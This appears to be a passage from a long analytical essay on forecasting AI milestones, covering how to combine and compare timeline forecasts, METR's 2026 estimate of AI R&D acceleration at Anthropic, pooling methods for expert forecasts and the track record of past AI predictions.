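| Later (20%) | after 2029: 6% | after 2030: 6% | after 2031: 4% | after 2032: 4% |

In three cells, the late stage arrives in 2028 or earlier, and their probabilities add up to 6 + 6 + 9 = 21%. The cells for 2029 add 4 + 9 + 9 = 22%, which makes 43% by the end of 2029.

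The median for the late stage is 2030, one year later than the sum of the early milestone's median (2028) and the median gap (one year). The late stage has only a 43% chance of arriving by 2029, and adding the cells for 2030 brings the total to at least 58%. The medians do not add because the early milestone and the gap can each fall only one year below their medians but can exceed them by decades.

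Subtracting medians fails for the same reason. The two medians here, 2028 and 2030, are two years apart, but the median gap is one year. Means can be added, but a forecast that allows for "never" has no finite mean, as the first section explained.

The error grows with the number of stages. A commenter in the forum thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* made this point about scenarios built from the most likely next steps. Suppose a story has five stages, each with a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage gets a total of five years. The chance that all five stages go that quickly is only 3%, and the average total is nine and a half years.

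### When a short wait makes a short gap likely

For AI, the time until the first milestone and the time from it to the later one probably share some causes. If current training methods are good enough to produce AC by 2028, they may also be good enough for most of the progress needed after that. If AC takes until 2035 because those methods stall, the same obstacles could slow the next stage too.

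Suppose the forecaster now gives gaps of zero, one, two and more years chances of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% if the early milestone arrives by the end of 2028. If it arrives later, she gives them 10%, 30%, 30% and 30%. The early milestone has an even chance of arriving by then, so the gap has the same overall chances as before. The forecast for the late stage still changes:

| Assumption about the gap | Late stage by 2027 | By 2028 | By 2029 |
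|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the first wait | 6% | 21% | 43% |
| Short wait makes a short gap more likely | 10% | 31% | 45% |
| Short wait makes a long gap more likely | 2% | 11% | 41% |

The median is 2030 in all three rows, so publishing only the median would hide the differences between them. Linking the two waits raises the chance of a very early arrival by half. It also raises the chance of a very late one, because a slow first stage then tends to come with a slow second stage.

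The last row swaps the two sets of chances. It might suit a forecast of when people will widely adopt a capability. If the capability arrived early, companies and regulators would have had less time to prepare for it and might take longer to use it.

The link also affects how a forecaster should respond to news. If the early milestone arrives in 2027, the chance that the late stage follows by the end of 2028 is 60% when the waits are independent and 80% when a short wait makes a short gap more likely. When the waits are linked in this way, evidence that AC is close brings the forecast for superintelligence forward both by moving the expected date of AC earlier and by shortening the expected gap after it.

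### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027* used gaps even to date the automation of coding. Its milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that could do all the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. One of its two methods extended METR's time horizon, and the other was called "benchmarks and gaps".

It began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven research engineering tasks on which human experts typically got eight hours each. The forecasters projected when AI would saturate it, or do about as well as the best people. They then listed what an AI with that score might still be unable to do:

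- finish projects much longer than the benchmark's tasks
- find its way around large, complicated bodies of code
- work without the quick, clear scores that the benchmark provides
- handle several connected projects at once
- use the specialised skills of a leading AI company
- do all of this fast enough and at a low enough cost

The forecasters estimated how long developers would need to close each gap, included extra time for gaps they had not thought of, and added these times to the date of saturation. They also shortened the total time to account for AI's help with the research.

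Such a list shows why a perfect benchmark score would not be enough, and readers can dispute one item without rejecting the rest. The sum is right only if each estimate covers just the time still needed after the earlier gaps have closed. A single advance in training might let AI handle both longer projects and larger bodies of code, so counting the full time for each would make the forecast date too late. Leaving out an obstacle would make it too early. The same problem arises when forecasters multiply the probabilities of a chain of required steps, rather than adding months as they do here.

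The method also relies least on data for the part of the forecast that matters most. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores, but they have to guess how long most of the gaps will take. As AI gets closer to saturating the benchmark, those guesses account for a larger share of the estimated time remaining.

### When AI speeds up research

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this approach with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research and uses the simulation to estimate the time between milestones. Once AI has taken over the coding, progress depends mainly on how much computing power is available for experiments and how well the experiments are chosen. AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, so the company learns more from each experiment. This leads to better software, which raises effective compute and improves AI's research taste again. This loop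 moves AI from AC to SAR and on towards TED-AI and ASI.

A simplified calculation shows how much the loop can shorten a gap. Suppose SAR is two years of progress beyond AC at the historical pace. If AI triples the pace, the gap is eight months. If the speed-up instead grows in step with progress, from twofold at AC to sixfold at SAR, the gap is

24 / (6 − 2) × ln(6/2) = 6.6 months.

However, research also gets harder as people and machines use up the easier ideas. If each doubling of software efficiency makes research 40% faster, but each doubling needs 20% more research than the one before, then each takes 1.2/1.4, or 86%, as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take 33 months. If each doubling needs 60% more research instead, each takes 14% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take almost ten years.

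Forecasters call the faster case a software-only singularity, because progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds more chips. In the slower case, a company could reach SAR and still wait years for superintelligence. A modest disagreement about how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore affect a superintelligence forecast more than a large disagreement about the date of AC.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but Lifland expects coding uplift to grow more slowly and then moves the model's dates later. Before November 2026, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, while Lifland's median was around 2030. Kokotajlo's median for AC had been mid-2028 in April, so his medians for the two milestones were roughly half a year apart. As in the invented example, that difference need not equal his median estimate of the time between the milestones.

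### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence about how strong the loop already is. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

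thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the conclusions at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

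METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That counts against one version of the economists' argument that rising inputs explain the faster progress, but other inputs, such as more staff or more experiments, could still explain it.

The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the Anthropic-only figure could be the better guide.

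METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The article adds that employees said in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

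A large rise in individual speed would still be consistent with METR's estimate. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that engineers would have to work about ten times faster to speed up AI progress by 70%. Anthropic's staff reported a far smaller average speedup in April, about fourfold.

Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of this. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff did not entirely agree among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

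Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and METR might share the second, which is a safety concern, but neither makes the public evidence stronger. Readers have only the index and its range of 1.1 to 2.9, unless they trust METR's staff enough to give weight to what the staff saw.

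In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence, and describes how selective disclosure had affected an earlier figure. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

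The difference also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### SAR moves to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) five days after METR's report and moved their forecasts sharply earlier. All of them now thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They called METR's report their biggest single source of evidence.

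They first worked out how much of the acceleration came from AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure they used. Doing the same with the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4. They calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 puts AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In Kokotajlo's version of their own model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

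They then dated SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
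| Use a simple model of a software-only singularity by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because the remaining simulations include further automation and usually start from a high level of research taste. In the median case, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later, because most of the simulations this excludes had AI's contribution growing faster than that.

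In these forecasts, the gap between SAR and TED-AI has become very short. An AI that reaches TED-AI should also be able to do the work of SAR, so if SAR arrives before 2028, the chance that TED-AI does too is the probability of TED-AI before 2028 divided by that of SAR. If a forecaster is certain that SAR will arrive in 2027 and gives TED-AI only a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, the chance that TED-AI follows within the same year is still 35%. If she gives SAR 70% and TED-AI 50%, the chance is 71%.

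The methods agree more closely than one would expect from so many, but some could be wrong for the same reason. METR's estimate and the figures on automated tasks both come from inside Anthropic, so if the company's recent progress was a temporary burst, both would make SAR seem closer than it is. Several of the methods also assume that a recent trend will continue. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They had not worked out why their model had been so wrong, and they warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

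### Doubts about 2027

How far a forecaster should move depends partly on whether she trusts the measurement or the model it contradicts. Suppose she starts with the model's 4% chance of so large a speed-up and thinks METR's report is ten times as likely if the speed-up is real. Her odds go from 4:96 to 40:96, or about 29%. If she gives SAR in 2027 an 80% chance when the speed-up is real and 15% when it isn't, her overall probability is

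0.29 × 0.80 + 0.71 × 0.15 = 0.34, or 34%.

But she may think the model never deserved so much trust. If she starts from 20% instead, she ends up at 71% for the speed-up and 61% for SAR in 2027 on the same evidence. The inputs are invented, but they show how people could read the same report and end up on opposite sides of 50%.

The lower part of METR's range would have surprised few people. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the total acceleration was 1.3, AI's share is about 1.2, within his range. If it was 1.4, as in METR's comparison across all developers, AI's share is about 1.3. Anyone who finds these lower figures more accurate has little reason to move their forecast for SAR years earlier.

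Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that progress has roughly doubled in speed but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He thought many people were correcting for having ignored what the companies had been saying for months, and that some were overcorrecting. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change a forecast date substantially, and past measurements are noisy. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

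His caution makes sense because METR measured the pace of progress, not the distance left. At double the old pace, SAR would take six months to reach if it is one year of progress away, and two years, until late 2028, if it is four years away. A further speed-up would shorten both waits, but the forecaster still needs to know how good AI's research taste is now. In most of the surviving simulations, that taste is assumed to match a median researcher's. This fits poorly with METR's other finding that month. Its staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, though Anthropic's unreleased models may do better. McCandlish also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

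It is also unclear whether the faster pace will last. The models Anthropic has released could be explained by a single jump, at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and adding recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If SAR were three years away at the old pace in November 2026, it would arrive in late 2029 if the jump was a one-off that had already happened, or in mid-2028 if progress continued at 1.9 times the old pace. For SAR to arrive in 2027, AI would have to speed up research further, or SAR would have to be less than three years away at the old pace.

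METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of its pace in the following weeks.

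## Comparing forecasts of different milestones

METR's report prompted a series of warnings about the coming year, many of them about different events. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three examples. Kokotajlo now expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Of the three, only Kokotajlo was saying what he thought would probably happen.

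thezvi lists further dates that people mix up in these discussions, such as when humans can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge and when everyone is dead.

Two forecasts have to match in four respects before anyone can compare their dates:

- The milestone, including whether it marks a capability, its deployment or its effects.
- The statistic, such as the mode or the median.
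- The condition. Some forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and others count only the cases in which the milestone arrives before 2100.
- The date of the forecast, because people change their minds when new models and new measurements come out.

### Correcting 2027 and 2050

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a median of 2050 for AGI. In November, Lifland and colleagues said the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027, which is 23 years before the AGI median.

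The November date is for SAR, while the panel's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, is much closer to TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% probability that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. At 65%, its median arrival date is still 2027 or earlier, but at 35% it is 2028 or later.

The statistics differ too. The panel's 2050 is a conditional median, and over all cases the median lies somewhere between 2050 and about 2062.

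The panelists also answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report, so it is fairer to compare their answers with the AI Futures Project's forecasts from that spring. In April, the project moved its medians for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half, which puts Kokotajlo's in about mid-2029 and Lifland's in about mid-2033.

| Correction | AI Futures Project | Expert panel | Difference |
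|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 2050 | 23 years |
| Use TED-AI instead of SAR | 2027 or later | 2050 | 23 years or less |
| Count all cases, not only arrivals before 2100 | 2027 or later | 2050 to 2062 | up to 35 years |
| Use forecasts from spring 2026 | mid-2029 and mid-2033 | 2050 to 2062 | about 17 to 33 years |

The date of a forecast matters a lot in these comparisons. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update cited Kokotajlo as giving a 23% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. If his November figure lies anywhere in the group's range, his estimate rose by at least 12 percentage points in about three months.

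The available data aren't enough to correct for different assumptions about a slowdown. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, the April ones left the question open, and the panel's answers cover futures with and without one. Comparing them on the same basis would require each side's estimates of a slowdown's probability and likely length. For example, a 25% chance of a slowdown that kept TED-AI from arriving in 2027 would lower the 35–65% range to 26–49%. The panel's date also includes the unknown length of time its members would take to agree that AGI exists.

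Both missing corrections would probably bring the two sides closer, since they would move the panel's date for the capability itself earlier. But they would have to move it by at least 17 years to remove the disagreement. A slow panel and a possible slowdown seem unlikely to account for that much, so most of the difference probably comes from different expectations about AI.

### A comparison that needs no conversion

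Sometimes a late stage implies an earlier one, as TED-AI implies SAR. In such cases

F_late(t) ≤ F_early(t) for every year t,

because every future that contains the late stage by year t also contains the early one. The late stage can't have a higher probability by any date, and its median can't come first.

This rule allows some comparisons between people without an estimate of the gap between the milestones. thezvi puts SAR in 2027 below 50%, so he must also put TED-AI before 2028 below 50%. Anyone at the AI Futures Project who puts TED-AI before 2028 at 60% therefore disagrees with him. A figure of 40% wouldn't show whether they disagree, because he could hold the same view.

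A forecaster who uses the same rule to check her own dates has to check more than the medians. Suppose her median dates are 2030 for AI that automates coding and 2033 for superintelligence. These are in the right order, but if she also gives coding a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and superintelligence a 15% chance, she has contradicted herself, provided that superintelligence includes the ability to automate coding. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave TED-AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so he must give AC at least a 23% chance by then. An AC median around mid-2028 is easily consistent with that.

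The 2023 survey of AI researchers fails the test. 80,000 Hours gives the median chances that AI could do an AI researcher's job by two dates. The table compares these with the median chances for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) from respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years.

| Milestone | Median chance by 2033 | Median chance by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
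| HLMI (every task) | 10% | 30% |
| An AI researcher's job | 5% | 10% |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 0% | 2% |

Machines that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the top row should be no higher than the middle one, but it is two to three times as high. The bottom row is below the middle one, as it should be, so the contradiction appears only between groups that read different questions, as with the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

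An apparent failure can also come from a condition that someone has dropped. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100 in Samotsvety (2022). In the same year the team gave AGI only 73%, according to Samotsvety (2023). If transformative AI requires AGI, those numbers look impossible. But the 81% leaves out futures in which some catastrophe comes before transformative AI. With a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, the overall figure is

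0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, or 73%,

and the contradiction disappears. Two of the team's members put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80% to 90%, because of catastrophes, so 10% is in line with what they believed. AI might also transform the world without meeting the team's definition of AGI, and then the rule would not apply at all.

### Assumed gaps and bridges

When neither milestone implies the other, or when an implication is too weak to settle the comparison, a forecaster can convert one date into another by adding an assumed gap. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland did this in April 2025, adding a year to his median of 2030 for a superhuman coder to get 2031 for TED-AI. The result is approximate, since adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, but an error of a few months hardly matters in a forecast that spans decades.

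Comparing forecasts of different milestones requires an estimate of the time between them, and a wrong estimate can shift the comparison by years. By January 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for AC, a milestone close to the superhuman coder, and January 2035 for TED-AI, so the gap had grown from one year to three. His model put the two milestones about six years apart. He moved AC a year and a half later than the model's date and TED-AI a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out AI's help with designing hardware and its effects on the wider economy. Adding the old one-year gap to his AC median would put TED-AI two years earlier than his own median for it, and relying on the model would put it later.

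If someone forecasts only one milestone, the gap between the medians of people who forecast both can be used to estimate the missing one. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for AC and TED-AI were about one year apart, and Lifland's were about three years apart. Suppose a third forecaster had given a median of mid-2029 for AC that month but no forecast for TED-AI. Adding these gaps to mid-2029 gives an estimated TED-AI median between mid-2030 and mid-2032.

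The forecaster with the earlier dates also has the shorter gap, which suggests using ratios instead of gaps in years. For Kokotajlo, TED-AI was about 1.4 times as far away as AC, and for Lifland about 1.7 times. Multiplying the third forecaster's wait of three and a quarter years by these ratios gives dates between late 2030 and late 2031, a narrower range. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland are colleagues who use the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an outsider would think. The AI Impacts surveys have thousands of respondents, but they can't show how far apart one person would place HLMI and FAOL, because each respondent dates only one of the two.

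### Putting many forecasts on one scale

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how 15 forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026, including those of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Greenblatt, Amodei, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Metaculus community. The chart treats them all as forecasts of the same milestone, the point at which machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

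A fuller version of the post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, explains that forecasters qualified only if they had made at least two forecasts, with specific dates, some indication of uncertainty and a similar definition of AGI. Following the same people avoids a problem with forecasting sites, where the median can move when different people start answering, even if nobody has changed their mind.

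Most forecasters in the chart moved their predictions to earlier dates up to early 2025. Most of those who changed their predictions during 2025 chose later dates, including Amodei and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours chose an earlier date that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

The author used his judgement to make the forecasts comparable. He included forecasts whose definitions he thought were close enough, rounded the forecasts to four dates and often had to guess an 80% interval. He admits that it is debatable whether a superhuman coder is AGI in the same sense as AI that can do 99% of remote work. Judging by Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, treating coding and general cognitive work as one milestone could shift a date by one to three years, which is as large as many of the movements in the chart. If someone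 uses the same definition each time, this error mostly cancels out in the change between their forecasts, so the chart is better evidence of which way forecasts moved than of the dates themselves. But the author warns that individuals sometimes change definitions between forecasts, in which case even the direction may be wrong.

In 2021, Karnofsky combined forecasts of different milestones from several technical reports to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. He mainly meant AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He argued that the reports forecast AI at least as capable as this, so their probabilities should, if anything, be too low for his milestone. This is the implication rule again, with the added assumption that the gap between the milestones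 is small.

In 2022, a team of volunteers reviewed whether his forecast fitted three of those reports.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 25% | 49% | 69% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 18% | over 50% | 80% |
| Davidson's count of past failures | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

The reviewers found Karnofsky's numbers consistent with the reports. This test was easy to pass, because the reports' probabilities for 2100 range from 20% to 80% and most forecasts would fall within that range. The reviewers also fitted a smooth curve to each report's figures for 2036 and 2100. The curves gave probabilities of 11% to 42% for 2060, below Karnofsky's 50%. This gap is mainly due to the curves, which give Cotra's report about 40% by 2060, although her median of 2050 implies at least 50%.

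A plain average of the three reports gives 56% by 2100. To reach 67%, Karnofsky must have given Davidson's report only about 14% of the weight, if he weighted the other two equally. The reviewers suggested that he state his weights. They also noted that six of the nine pieces he cited came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped run, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups.

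80,000 Hours instead used the same statistic for every forecast, comparing the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance. These years ranged from 2026 for the leaders of AI companies to 2047 for the XPT superforecasters. The milestones still differ, and the forecasts date from 2022 to January 2025. The comparison lists Samotsvety under Metaculus's four-part definition, but the team used only an adversarial Turing test, in which the AI competes with a well-informed person who can consult experts. That test leaves out the definition's robotic assembly task. The writer averaged the forecasts only informally and concluded that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility and that many expect it much later, a conclusion broad enough to hold despite these differences.

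Epoch AI averaged the forecasts of five models, weighting each by how much its staff trusted the method. The result was a 54% chance of transformative or general AI by 2100, with a median of 2089. One of the five models forecasts a different technology, whole brain emulation, which is a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. Because the weights measure trust in the method, a careful forecast is not given less weight for predicting the wrong milestone. Epoch AI warned readers to take the averages with "an extra pinch of salt" for this reason. Any dashboard that averages questions with different criteria also assumes that the differences between milestones are small or cancel out.

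The combined forecast also depends on how much weight each model gets. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 42% and Davidson's 50%, which puts the probability of arrival by 2100 at about 46% across all five models. Another gave them 83% and 8%, which raises it to about 68%.

### How much disagreement is about definitions

Asking forecasters the same question tests whether their dates differ only because they define AGI differently. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, answered the same question in a discussion published in November 2023, each giving a median date for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time.

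| Forecaster | Median wait | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

The three forecasts had the same milestone, statistic and forecast date, yet their answers ranged from four to 40 years. The forecasters may have had different ideas of the last few jobs to be automated, but that could hardly explain so wide a range.

In January 2023, eight members of the Samotsvety forecasting team also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, although they used one definition and met on one day to discuss their predictions. Their medians ranged from 2034 to 2060, and the probabilities they gave for AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. The team had asked them to interpret the definition in spirit rather than to the letter, so they may have read it differently. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain some of the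 disagreement but not all of it. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Definitions matter more for some pairs of milestones than for others. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for AC and TED-AI were about one year apart, and Lifland's were about three years apart. The two forecasters differed from each other by two years on AC and four on TED-AI, so the choice of forecaster mattered somewhat more than the choice of milestone. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the median by 69 years. When two forecasts are far apart, it therefore helps to check first whether one of them requires machines to be able to do every occupation.

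### Pooling forecasts

Averaging the years, the obvious way to combine forecasts of the same milestone, can produce a date that no forecaster believes in. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2028 and gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 10% chance of 2060 or later. Another has a median of 2064 and gives a 5% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 95% chance of 2060 or later. The average of their medians is 2046, a year to which neither gives any probability.

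Averaging their probabilities keeps both views. The combined forecast is

(90% + 5%) / 2 = 47.5% by 2030,

then nothing until 2060, and 52.5% from 2060 onwards. A planner can see from this that she needs to prepare for an early arrival and a late one. The combined median is less helpful. It falls after 2060, but if the first forecaster's weight rises from 50% to 55%, the chance by 2030 becomes 52% and the median jumps to 2030 or earlier. When forecasters fall into separate camps, the probabilities for several years are much more stable than any single date.

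Many forecasters prefer to average odds instead of probabilities. To take the geometric mean of odds, they convert each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n forecasters and convert the result back. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event 1% and 10%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, so the pooled odds are

√(1/99 × 1/9) = 1/29.8,

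or a probability of 3.2%. The plain average is 5.5%. The geometric mean is lower because it treats the step from 10% to 1% as a large difference in confidence, whereas to a plain average it is only nine points.

Supporters of the geometric mean point to two large comparisons in which it beat both the plain average and the median. It also gives the same result whether the group pools its forecasts before or after taking in new evidence. If both experts learn something that multiplies their odds by five, the geometric mean gives 14.3% in either order, while the plain average gives 22.5% if they pool first and 20.3% if they pool afterwards.

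Critics reply with cases in which one expert is simply wrong. If one surveyor puts the chance that a house will collapse tonight at 50% and another at one in ten trillion, the geometric mean of odds is about one in three million. But if exactly one of them is right and nobody knows which, the chance is about 25%, which is the plain average. A forecast of 0% is even worse, because it makes the pooled odds zero whatever everyone else thinks. Some researchers gave that answer for FAOL in 2023. In 2022, Samotsvety reduced the influence of extreme answers by removing the highest and lowest forecasts before taking the geometric mean.

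A sensible compromise is to choose the pooling method according to the type of forecast. A plain average suits models with incompatible assumptions, because they can't all be right. The geometric mean is better suited to forecasts from people who have each weighed all the evidence they know of. Epoch AI took this approach, using a plain weighted average for the five models and the geometric mean of odds for five forecasts based on judgement. The pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts. Part of that gap could come from the pooling method, but most of the individual models also had later medians than the individual people.

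When forecasters roughly agree, the choice of pooling method hardly matters. The table shows three ways of pooling Samotsvety's eight forecasts from 2023. Atkinson, who updated Epoch AI's review, fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers before combining them.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 63% | 82% |
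| Geometric mean of odds after fitting curves | 28% | 59% | 89% |

The averaging method changes the figure for 2100 by one point, and the curve-fitting changes it by seven. A gamma curve, like a lognormal, assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving, so it can't represent the views of the two members who doubted that the probability of AGI would ever reach 90%.

The dates for a 90% chance differ more. Samotsvety averaged its members' years and got 2164, but that average covers only six of the eight members because the two doubters had no such year. Atkinson's curves reach 90% in 2104. They also reach 10% in 2024, although the earliest year any member gave for 10% was 2025. An average of the members' own probabilities could not reach 10% before 2025, so the earlier date must come from the curves.

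## How such forecasts have done

So far, people can score only forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test results, company revenues and single tasks like writing a school essay. Neither superintelligence nor the automation of all work has happened, and most forecasts allow decades more for them.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for her other percentages. Checking this requires many forecasts and a record of their probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the coming year, has graded 69 of its predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record would be fair if each prediction had been given a 50% chance, but poor at 90%.

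The Brier score grades the probabilities themselves. For each event, take the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) supplies a small example. The median forecaster gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for model autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the score is

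(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the penalty comes from the 30%. Three questions are far too few to show whether the forecasters were badly calibrated or unlucky.

### Researchers and superforecasters

The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about the automation of all work and 32 narrower milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) graded the answers. The median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The researchers correctly expected AI to write high-school history essays in 2023.

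AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came sooner than the median date and none came later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success that early. Some had been reached before the survey. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median date for that level of play was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months of the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

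Alexander suspects that the 2016 answers were accurate partly by luck. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date of the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had a firm date in mind, and it would have moved six years if they always answered "about six years." Researchers who always give that answer will appear to have foresight if they are asked six years before the event.

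Forecasting experts did no better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about how well AI would do on tests. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

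| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

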